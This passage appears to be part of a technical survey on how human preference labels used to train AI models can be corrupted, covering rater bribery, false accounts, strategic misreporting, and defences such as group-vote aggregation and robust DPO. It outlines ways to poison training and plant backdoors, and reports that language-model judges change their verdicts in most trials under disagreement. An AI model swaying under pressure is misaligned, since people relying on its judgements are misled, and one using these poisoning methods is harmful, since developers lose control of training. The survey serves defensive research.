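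Rates of suspected language model use can differ widely between recruitment channels. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two platforms where researchers hire participants. Its detection method flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for using a language model. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. The samples are small and the participants were answering a survey, so the percentages do not carry over to professional raters.

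Raters who consult the same assistant no longer vote independently. Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, and 30 of them copy the answer of one assistant, which picks B. If the other 70 prefer A by 42 to 28, B still wins by 58 to 42. In the bribery model, each of those 30 votes would have its own price, but anyone who could influence the assistant would get them all at once.

### Voting rules that withstand false identities

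A false-name-proof voting rule, under which nobody gains by voting again under another name, seems to be what an open rating system needs, but the price is very high. Conitzer, in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, also requires participation, meaning that nobody does better by staying away. He considers neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike, and allows them to use chance. Every neutral rule that meets both requirements works as follows:

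- With some fixed probability, it picks an alternative at random and ignores the votes.
- Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random. If all voters prefer the same one, that one wins. If they disagree, the rule flips a fair coin.

With the ten raters from the earlier example, every pair of responses has at least one rater on each side, so A, B and C each win with probability one third. The rule would treat a pair as a coin toss even if 9,999 raters agreed and one dissented. Someone who casts an extra vote can't gain much from it because a majority has no effect.

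Deterministic voting rules do no better. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no such rule can be neutral and meet both requirements if voters may rank the alternatives in any order. To meet both with a deterministic rule, the developer would have to favour some responses before anyone voted.

These results assume that additional votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) considers the case where each one has a cost, which discourages people from voting again to gain a small advantage. With two alternatives, the best rule becomes much more useful, and its probability of picking the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

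The theory of costly voting reflects the purpose of identity checks, which is to make a second account expensive. For paid raters, however, the cost can be negative, because the platform pays for every label. A second account may bring in a second income, so someone who wants to influence the AI model could earn money while doing it. For users' thumbs-up ratings, the cost may be close to zero. The theory applies best to a platform where an account takes real effort to open and earns nothing.

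The alternative is to look for false identities and remove them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) tried this on an open system in which reviewers rate AI agents registered on three blockchains. It flagged reviewers whose accounts had shared sources of funding, which suggests common ownership but does not prove it. These made up 59.2%, 73.5% and 90.6% of reviewers on the three blockchains. Removing their ratings often left an agent with no ratings at all, and so no honest result to restore, whereas the model of control by deleting voters assumes that enough voters remain to produce a winner.

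### Weighted voters and unknown rules

Raters who supply many labels resemble voters with large weights, and large weights make control NP-hard under the Borda count. Faliszewski and colleagues mention that a weight can also stand for the trust a system places in a voter, as when a developer counts an expert's label several times, or for a group of people who vote the same way. In one of their examples, a department chair schedules a meeting during a research conference so that such a group of colleagues cannot attend.

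Weighted control can therefore model unequal workloads and the loss of a supplier. If the four BCA raters in the earlier example all work for one company, ending its contract counts as a single deletion and makes A the winner. Faliszewski and colleagues make a similar point about internet voting, where an attacker may have to suppress all the votes that pass through a provider or none.

However, the model treats weights as given, while a rater's weight grows with the work the developer assigns and the rater accepts. If the developer caps each rater's weight, raters have a reason to split their work between accounts, and false identities start to give them extra influence.

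Attackers may also not know how the developer will count the votes. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would count heavily. Anyone planning an attack around the old weights would have had to revise it.

*Bribery and Voter Control under Voting-Rule Uncertainty* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) models this situation by giving the attacker a list of possible rules and requiring the attack to make $p$ win under all of them. In the example with ten raters, B already wins the Borda count but would lose to A if the developer kept only the majority's choice on each pair. An attacker who wants B to win under both methods needs to add two raters who rank the responses BCA. Then A ties with both B and C, and B beats C.

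Uncertainty about the voting rule can make the best attack harder to compute. Under 2-approval, each voter gives a point to their top two candidates, and under veto, each gives a point to every candidate except the one they rank last. Control by adding voters is easy under either rule alone, but NP-complete when $p$ must win under both. It remains easy when $p$ must win under both plurality and veto.

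Planning an attack can even become easier when $p$ must win under two voting rules instead of one. Under majority voting, a candidate must be the first choice of more than half of the voters. Bucklin voting starts with the same condition and, if nobody meets it, counts second choices too, then third choices, and so on. Adding voters is hard to plan for Bucklin alone. But an attacker who needs $p$ to win under both rules can plan for majority voting alone, because a majority winner always wins under Bucklin too.

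This extension can model an attacker who does not know the training procedure, provided there is a known list of possible procedures. A developer can choose from a continuous range of weights, filters and training settings, so a real list would be infinite. Keeping the procedure secret may force an attacker to use more votes, but the complexity results do not guarantee that it will make the attack harder to plan.

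### Raters who arrive one at a time

Ratings usually arrive over weeks or months, and nobody knows in advance what the later ones will be. *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) studies an election chair who faces the same uncertainty about votes. In its example, a dean collects paper ballots around a table, reads each one and can slip a limited number into a pocket. The dean must decide whether to pocket each ballot before seeing the next.

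In the formal problem, the chair ranks the candidates and wants at least one winner to be a given candidate, $d$, or one ranked at least as high. The question is whether the chair can act on the current voter in a way that guarantees success whatever the later voters do, provided the chair also makes the best choices from then on.

This has the form of a game in which the chair and the voters take turns, and a winning plan must give the chair a reply to every possible response. Such problems often belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains all of NP, and its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete, are probably much harder than anything in NP.

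Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that online control by adding, deleting or partitioning voters is PSPACE-complete for some voting rules, even with two candidates. For adding and deleting, they built a strange rule that reads a logical formula from a candidate's name. The chair's decisions about whom to add or delete set half of the formula's variables to true or false, and other people's votes set the rest. All the candidates win if the formula comes out true, and otherwise none do. The winners are quick to compute once the votes are in, but planning ahead is hard because the chair must allow for every way that later votes could set their variables.

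If the chair may add or delete only a fixed number of voters, the problem drops to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. The problem can still be as hard as any other in coNP.

No developer would choose a rule like that. The construction was meant to find how hard control can ever be. In *Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections*, the shorter conference version, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe leave open whether control is PSPACE-complete for any natural rule. Under plurality, control by adding or deleting voters stays easy. A chair who wants $p$ to win deletes the current voter if that person supports the leading rival. To check whether victory is certain, the chair assumes that all remaining voters will vote for the strongest rival. Online control by partitioning voters, however, is coNP-hard even under plurality.

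Suppose $p$ leads by 100 votes after the current decision, and the chair has 20 deletions left. Then $p$ is certain to win if at most 120 voters are still to come, because the chair can delete 20 of them and the other 100 can at most produce a tie, which counts as a win. With two responses to a prompt, plurality and the Borda count are the same rule, so this calculation also applies when raters take turns judging a single pair of responses.

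An attacker rarely needs that kind of certainty. If 1,000 voters remain and each is equally likely to support $p$ or the rival, a lead of 100 has about a 99.9% chance of holding even without deletions. The answer to the worst-case question would still be "no". In a pool with no limit on future raters, the answer is "no" for any lead.

Online control reflects the fact that raters arrive in sequence and that their future votes are unknown, but the chair still knows who will vote and in what order. The chair must also decide immediately, while a developer who stores the labels can remove a rater months later and retrain the model. Immediate decisions are more realistic when a developer keeps updating a model on new feedback, because each batch changes the model before the next one arrives. The worst-case guarantee even allows later voters to react to what has happened so far, but it assumes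 a fixed list of candidates, whereas an updated model writes new responses for the next raters to judge.

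## Raters whose preferences are noisy, unformed or strategic

In the bribery problems that Faliszewski and colleagues defined, each voter knows which of any two candidates they prefer. Raters don't always know which option they prefer, they make mistakes, and some have reasons to hide what they think.

### Four explanations for one label

In the earlier example with ten raters, B beats A in the Borda count by 13 points to 12, and four of the raters marked B as better than A. Any one of those four labels could have several explanations:

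| Explanation | What the rater thinks | Likely answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A is better, but the rater misread or misclicked | A |
| Honest disagreement | B is better | B |
| No settled opinion | Nothing definite until the question came up | A or B, depending on wording, order or mood |
| Deliberate misreporting | A is better, but a label for B serves some purpose | B |

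The data look the same in every case, but the correct result depends on why the rater chose B. If the label was a slip, A should have won by 13 points to 12. Asking the rater again can expose slips and unsettled opinions, but an honest dissenter and a determined liar will both choose B again.

A developer can't infer intent from a surprising label either. Suppose A leads B by two points, so that honest raters choose B 12% of the time, and 5% of the labels come from paid raters who always choose B. A label for B then has a 31% chance of coming from a paid rater, and a developer who discarded all such labels would lose more than two honest ones for every paid one. A rater's whole record is more informative. An honest rater with typical tastes would choose the weaker response on five such pairs in a row about once in 40,000 times, although an honest rater with unusual tastes might do so every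 time.

### What a bribe costs when the honest label is a probability

Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a careful and honest rater's label is partly random. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and each has a 55% chance of choosing B. If B gets 55 votes, an attacker has to flip six to make A win. But the same raters could easily have given B 50 or 60 votes, and the attacker would then have to flip one or eleven. About 13% of the time, A would win without an attack. The margin of victory in one set of labels therefore doesn't determine how many labels an attacker would have to flip if the same raters voted again.

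The cost of a single bribe is just as unclear. If the attacker pays one of these raters to choose A, the payment changes the label 55% of the time, and the rest of the time the rater would have chosen A anyway. Nobody can check which happened, because there was never an honest label to compare with. A budget that counts changed ballots is therefore not well defined.

Defenders of the bribery model can reply that it should treat each voter's probability of voting a given way as the ballot. The lobbying model of Binkele-Raible and colleagues already does this, and it lists prices for changing each voter's probability. In their example, raising one voter's probability of voting yes on one referendum from 0.4 to 0.7 costs $100, regardless of how that voter would have voted on the day.

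If an attacker pays ten of the 100 raters always to choose A, the attack succeeds about half the time. Paying 21 raises the chance of success to about 91%, and 21 is the smallest number that reaches at least 90%, so the attack again has a definite cost. The same table of probabilities covers random error and honest disagreement. An error-prone rater's probability of choosing A is somewhat away from zero or one, and a dissenter's differs from the majority's.

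A briber also can't be sure that a bribed vote will be counted. *Election with Bribed Voter Uncertainty* (2018) mentions a city council election in Wetumpka whose result changed after a judge threw out eight ballots. An attacker who bribes raters faces the same risk if the developer discards suspicious labels.

The reply assumes that each rater has a starting probability before the attack. The calculation for the 100 raters also assumes that their choices are independent. Both assumptions are reasonable for accidental clicks, but less so for people who form an opinion only when they see the question.

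### Random noise and aimed corruption

Random errors and deliberate attacks can reverse the same number of labels and have very different effects. Suppose each label has a chance $q$ of being reversed, whatever it is about. A response that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons will then, on average, win

$$p' = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, a higher $p$ still gives a higher $p'$, so the Borda order stays the same. In the example with ten raters, B wins 65% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 25%. If 30% of labels are reversed at random, the expected shares become 56%, 54% and 40%. B still comes first if there are enough labels, but reversing one well-chosen label among the original 30 puts A first.

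Random noise shrinks the differences between scores. If it reverses one label in six, a two-point lead falls to about 1.1. Halving every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$, so a developer could in principle correct for it by lowering $\beta$.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured this effect by training two small reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels reversed at random. The preferred response's average lead halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were reversed for the model with 2 billion. The 16% figure is close to what the formula predicts for a lead of two points. Accuracy on clean test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a developer who monitors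 only accuracy will miss most of the damage.

The noise still mattered when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers and scored the chosen answers with the model trained on unaltered labels. Picking helped less as the noise increased and did not help at all when half of the labels were reversed, though the noisy models' own scores for the chosen answers kept rising. Noisier models also relied more on answer length, which the simple formula leaves out.

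Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Raters are most likely to lack a settled opinion about close pairs, so their uncertainty may be concentrated in the comparisons where wrong labels do the most harm. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a rater who guesses gets about half of them right.

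### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice, sometimes while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu repeated this with AI responses. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, told them they had selected it and asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

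In 21% of the swaps, the explanation referred to content from the swapped response. One participant praised an answer about the name Lucifer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors and the participant had rejected it a moment earlier. Another 34.5% of the explanations fitted the original choice, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either response.

The clearest lesson from these results is that asking raters to review their own answers may not reveal that an intruder changed their labels after they submitted them. The 91% figure doesn't measure how many labels are arbitrary, because the swap came after the choice, and the explanations that fitted the original response suggest that many people had a reason for it. Nor does it measure corruption in ordinary labelling, where nobody swaps raters' choices. Participants could no longer see both responses side by side, and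 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed and not objected.

Language models used as judges have a different weakness, in that they often abandon a choice when someone disagrees with it. Wu first calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But when Wu openly disagreed with a choice and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice in 91% of trials. All 15 are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

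### Opinions that form during the question

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. On some issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost random answers.

They looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In 44 cases, the same person had rated exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They put each case into one of four groups:

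- No real opinion (25 cases). The content gave no basis for a stable preference, as with the greeting that one person scored three different ways.
- An opinion constructed on the spot (14 cases). One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A measurement error (4 cases), such as a rater who seemed not to have read the response.
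- A genuine but wavering preference (1 case).

This sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so we can't conclude that 57% of all labels express no opinion. The grouping also relies on the researchers' view of which content people could have an opinion about, and the ratings were scores rather than comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

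Their scheme has no category for raters who deliberately misreport their preferences. Someone who lies consistently would pass every consistency test and count as having a genuine preference. The tests could therefore remove many raters who have no opinion while keeping the attackers.

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the reply that labels are random draws. On this view, someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. They object that the same figure could come from someone with no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on wording or order. In their other dataset, PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a score of 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across all pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent,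 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The lobbying model's price list starts from the voter's current probability, which is a problem if a rater's probability depends on how the developer phrases the question. Each phrasing then has its own price list, and none of them is the rater's true one.

### Changing labels without paying anyone

An attacker who can edit the question raters are asked might not need to bribe anyone. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied how the task affects raters' choices, aiming to improve the data. Participants learned how a delivery game awards points and then compared pairs of routes. One route might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. The researchers tried to get participants to judge by one of these two standards without changing what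 they valued.

Displaying a number for one standard next to each route moved people's choices towards that standard, although nobody told them to use it. Training people in either standard also moved their choices towards it. Changing only the question they were asked had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. Training in the standard based on good decisions had no significant effect when people learned it in one game and then judged routes in another, perhaps because the training had tired them.

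Raters' beliefs about the system can also affect their preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of one crashing. Everyone then compared faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Those who saw the crash chose caution more often than those who saw the good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis counted only their most confident answers.

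Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the system does, so that their beliefs are accurate. They warn that someone could use the same method to steer labels by choosing unrepresentative examples. Both experiments used driving tasks, so we can't infer from them how much a change in instructions would change the labels on a chatbot's answers.

Even a small shift could be valuable to an attacker. Suppose new wording raises the share of raters who choose A from 45% to 52%. On 10,000 labels, that changes about 700 and puts A ahead, even though every rater answered honestly. A microbriber would have to pay for several hundred flips to get the same result. Collecting more labels doesn't help the developer, because the wording biases the new labels in the same direction. The editable project files that Business Insider's reporters found at Scale AI are a possible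 route for such an attack.

One edit changes how everyone who reads it is likely to answer, with no payment to any of them, so neither control nor bribery describes such an edit well.

### Raters with their own aims

Some raters may choose their labels to influence what the model becomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, people often changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes to teach it norms they didn't follow in their own judgements. An and Du note that the hidden Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

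In the example with ten raters, five rank the responses ABC and want A to win, but B leads by a point. If one of the five falsely marks C as better than B, B loses a point and ties with A. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives all three responses equal probability, A's probability rises from about 19% to almost 50%. If two of the five do this, A wins outright.

Kleine Buening and colleagues model raters who each value responses by a weighted sum of known features and label a fixed set of comparisons. Honest raters draw their labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities for their true weights, and strategic raters use the probabilities for other weights. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever the other raters do, no rater can expect a better model, judged by their true weights, from using false ones. The definition compares probabilities rather than individual labels,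 so a rater who corrects a random slip doesn't count as strategic.

They show that existing methods fail this test, including one that estimates each rater's weights and maximises the total value. In their example, response A scores 0.5 for each of two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Response B scores 0.75 for detail and zero for warmth. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth, so A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. That rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to zero. With more raters, one rater can make the result almost worthless to everyone else by falsely claiming to care intensely about a feature nobody values.

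### Why strategyproof training can be k times worse

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that preventing this completely requires a large sacrifice in performance. Their proof turns a training method into a voting rule. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater who gives their first choice a value of 1, their second choice slightly less, and the rest almost nothing. The winner is the response that training selects. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule.

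The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then applies. If a voting rule involves no chance and any of at least three candidates could win, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always follows the same voter.

Suppose the dictator slightly prefers A to B, while the other $k-1$ raters rank B first and A last. The dictator chooses A, which has a total value of about 1 across all raters, while B's total is almost $k$. A method that lets only two responses win does no better, because every rater may consider both nearly worthless. So any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy, however much data the developer collects.

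Using chance doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each rater has a different favourite but they all have the same second choice, which they like almost as much. Picking a rater at random and choosing their favourite is strategyproof, but it always selects a response that only one rater values highly instead of the shared second choice that would please everybody.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that RLHF itself has the same expected effect as this random dictatorship when raters always choose the response they prefer. Their result is compatible with the example in which burying B helped A, because the model uses its scores differently in the two cases. In their analysis, the model picks between two responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ exaggerates those probabilities, so a rater can gain a lot by changing which response leads.

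### Using the median rater

To avoid the $k$-fold loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept a small incentive for raters to lie. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

Suppose five raters give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, so the model should be warm. If the first rater claims a weight of −100, the average falls from 0.6 to −19, but the median stays at 1. Whatever that rater reports, the median will be between 1 and 2. This fits a general result from Wojtowicz and colleagues that a method is strategyproof exactly when, for each rater, the other raters' reports determine a menu of outcomes and the method picks that rater's favourite from it.

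The guarantees depend on $d$, the number of features, $k$, the number of raters, and $n$, the number of comparisons each rater labels. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy, the loss compared with that policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

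Doubling the number of raters reduces the first term, but each rater must then label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

The method also assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently. This is unrealistic for features such as length and detail, because a very short answer can't be very detailed. And it requires every rater's comparisons to cover the whole range of policies that could result from a lie.

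The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which doesn't always happen. If 60% of raters give warmth a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4, the average is 1 but the median is −1, and adding more raters in the same proportions leaves both unchanged.

Strategyproofness doesn't protect against false identities either. If the rater with a weight of −2 opens two more accounts, the median of the seven weights becomes −1 and the model turns cold.

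### How a payment turns manipulation into bribery

Kleine Buening and colleagues' raters choose their labels to get a model that they like, which is manipulation. A bribed rater may not care about the model at all. Let $J_h$ be the value a rater places on the model that results from honest labels, and $J_l$ the value of the one that results from lying. A strategyproof method ensures that $J_h \ge J_l$, but a rater who cares only about the model and money will still take a payment $m$ to lie if

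$$m > J_h - J_l$$

In a pool of thousands, one rater barely changes the model, so a rater loses almost nothing by lying and a small payment can be enough to persuade them. Strategyproofness removes a rater's own reason to lie but does little to deter them from lying for someone else. The guarantee also covers only one rater changing their report at a time, while a briber can coordinate many.

Once the briber has chosen and paid the raters, only a manipulation problem remains, which is why *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* calls bribery with prices "just a generalized manipulation".

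Developers can also pay raters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them against a known right answer. Such a scheme could force a briber to offer more. But if it simply pays raters for agreeing with one another, a rater who honestly disagrees earns more by giving the answer others are likely to give. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many settings.

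## How much corruption an aggregation method can withstand

An attacker who cannot compute the best attack may still find one that works. A developer gets a firmer guarantee from the minimum number of labels or raters that must change to alter the result. An attacker who controls fewer than that fails even with unlimited computing power.

### The margin of victory

An election's margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who must change their ballots to change the winner. It depends on the voting rule as well as the ballots. Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011), in *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, give an example with 29 voters, of whom 15 rank the candidates BAC, ten ABC and four CAB. B wins under plurality, and three of B's supporters would have to switch to A for A to win. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated and C's four votes go to A, so B wins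 by only 15 votes to 14 and one switch is enough.

Election officials audit results by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the electronic records, and the larger the margin, the fewer ballots they need to check. A developer could similarly have trusted raters rejudge a random sample of comparisons. But human feedback has no equivalent of a paper ballot to settle a mismatch, and an honest rater may disagree with the trusted one.

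A developer can also use the margin to check whether corruption could have changed a result after the labels are in. Suppose the result has a margin of 50 raters, and the developer is sure that at most 49 are corrupt. Honest labels from those raters would have given the same result, because changing it takes at least 50 raters.

Xia (2012), in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, studied how hard the margin of victory is to compute. For a rule that always returns one winner, the margin is at most $k$ exactly when destructive bribery can succeed with $k$ bribes. The computational hardness that someone might rely on to stop bribery therefore also makes it hard for an auditor to compute the margin. This is a drawback of Copeland voting, which is resistant to bribery, for anyone who needs to know how safe a result is.

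For the Borda count, the margin is easy to compute with any number of candidates. For each rival, an auditor works out how much the rival would gain on the winner from each ballot if it ranked the rival first and the winner last. The auditor then rewrites ballots, starting with those that give the largest gains, until the rival catches up. The margin is the smallest number of rewritten ballots that any rival needs.

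The margin of victory is much harder to compute for instant runoff. Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, conjectured that the problem is NP-complete, and Xia proved that even deciding whether changing one ballot can change the winner is NP-complete. Real elections turned out to be easier. According to *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015), the algorithm by Magrino and colleagues found the exact margin in 24 of 25 American races, and a newer one solved all 25 in under two seconds each. The exact calculation matters because the gap in the last round can be far larger than the true margin, as it was in the Australian seat of Balmain.

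Sampling can also help estimate the margin where computing it exactly is NP-hard, as Dey showed for Copeland voting. Under plurality, Dey's formula shows that a sample of about 17,700 ballots is enough to estimate the margin to within 5% of the electorate with 95% confidence, however many people voted.

Xia also studied the typical size of the margin when ballots are independent draws from the same distribution. For a large class of rules that includes the Borda count, the margin grows in proportion to either the number of voters or the square root of that number. Suppose raters compare two responses and each chooses A 55% of the time. The margin is about 500 with 10,000 raters and about 50,000 with a million. If the raters are evenly split, the typical margins are only about 34 and 340. Collecting more labels from an evenly split population therefore reduces the share of raters needed to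 change the result.

### Letting separately trained models vote

A recount covers only responses that raters have compared, but the trained model also scores responses to prompts that nobody rated. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to get a margin for any input. They worked with image classifiers, but a developer could apply the method to raters as follows:

- Assign each rater to one of 101 groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on that rater.
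- Train a separate reward model on each group's labels.
- For any two responses, let each model vote for the one it scores higher, and follow the majority.

A corrupted rater changes the data of one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 70 models prefer response A and 31 prefer B. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so the result is certain to withstand

$$\left\lfloor\frac{70-31}{2}\right\rfloor = 19$$

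corrupted raters. With 19, A still wins by 51 to 50. With 20, B might win by 51 to 50, but only if the 20 raters are in different groups that favoured A and each of them turns a whole model around.

A poor assignment rule can let one new account change every model. If the developer sorted raters by name and assigned them to groups in turn, an account added near the top of the list would move everyone below it to another group. Training must also be repeatable, so that a group with unchanged data produces an unchanged model. Levine and Feizi achieved this by fixing the order of the data and the random seed.

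The method does not depend on how a false label spreads inside a model, which election models do not capture. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the method covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. A single rater who plants a trigger affects one model in 101.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improved the guarantee by changing the voting rule. It treats the models as voters and the possible answers as candidates. The two answers with the most votes go into a second round, where each model votes for the one it scores higher.

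Suppose 45 of the 101 models put A first, 36 put B first and 20 put C first. A simple count of first choices withstands four corrupted raters. If 16 of C's 20 models prefer A to B, A beats B in the second round by 61 to 40, and that lead withstands ten corrupted raters.

The attacker now has other options, such as eliminating A in the first round or getting C into the second. Eliminating A takes at least 13 changed votes, because both rivals must overtake it and C starts 25 behind. If A would beat C by 70 to 31, getting C elected takes at least 20. The guarantee depends on the option that needs the fewest changed votes, so it stays at ten.

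On three image datasets, Rezaei and colleagues increased the share of images provably classified correctly after a given number of changes to the training data. The largest gains were 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. In some cases their method beat the previous best with about 1/32 as much training, though accuracy on clean data could fall slightly. The method doesn't help when there are only two responses to choose from, because the second round then repeats the first.

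### What the vote costs

Every additional group leaves less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They tested one version of the method against attackers who add or remove photographs, and another against attackers who can only change labels. The table gives the number of changes at which half of the test images were still provably classified correctly.

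| Models | Accuracy, any change | Additions or removals withstood | Accuracy, label flips only | Label flips withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

More models can produce a larger gap in votes, but only if each is accurate enough to vote correctly. With 1,000 models in the first version, the average model was right 23% of the time, and the vote got fewer than half of the images right even without an attack. The version for label flips did much better because all the models shared features learned from the unlabelled photographs, which the attacker could not alter. Reward models may be similar, since they can all start from the same pre-trained language model. That advantage shrinks if the responses come from a policy that earlier false labels have already changed.

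Training 1,000 models in the first version took about five hours on one graphics processor, compared with 75 minutes for 50. The developer must also run every model on every new input, which would take a lot of computation with 101 large reward models.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do much better than dividing the raters into groups and having the groups vote. If a model needs honest labels from 100 raters to judge a kind of prompt, the conjecture implies that a pool of 10,000 can withstand only on the order of 100 corrupted raters. With the pool divided into 100 groups of 100, the vote can withstand at most about 50, which is within a constant factor of that limit. But where every rater has judged the same two responses, counting their labels directly can be much safer than voting by group. If 1,010 raters prefer A by 606 to 404, no 100 of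 them can change the result.

The guarantee also covers only one input at a time. The 19 raters who cannot change the result on one prompt may change it on another where the models are more evenly split. A developer who trains a policy on the models' votes can still bound these raters' influence. If the votes on 90% of the training pairs withstand 19 raters, those raters can change at most 10% of the labels.

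False identities do more damage because the limit applies to accounts rather than people. If the rule spreads accounts evenly at random among the groups, one person with 34 accounts would reach about 20 of the 70 groups that favoured A. Someone who could predict the assignments would need only 20 accounts to reach 20 of those groups.

### Limiting the effect of false labels in training

Other defences keep a single model and change how it learns. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gave the first provable guarantees of this kind for RLHF on a fixed dataset. The guarantees hold if an attacker has altered at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, and the attacker may have changed both responses and labels. The method fits the scores, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit worst, and refits until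 the fit stops improving. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable scores consistent with the data.

Finding the best comparisons to drop is hard in general, so the method uses an approximate solution. How much the policy can lose depends on how well the data cover the possible responses. With very good coverage, the limit on this loss grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker conditions it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so halving it can require cutting the corrupted share to a quarter or a sixteenth, respectively. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) combines robustness with privacy for both RLHF and DPO. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) proves a $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ limit for several agents that learn together.

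Yang, Xu and Lai, who had studied how few flips an attack needs, propose a defence called Trim-K in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It drops the $K$ comparisons whose flips could move the DPO gradient most, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Trim-K scores each comparison by $s_i=\beta\|v_i\|$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the features of its two responses. Flipping a label reverses $v_i$ but does not change its length, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot influence which comparisons the method drops.

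With $s_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th largest score and $N$ for the number of comparisons, the average gradient differs from that of honest DPO by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}\;+\;\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

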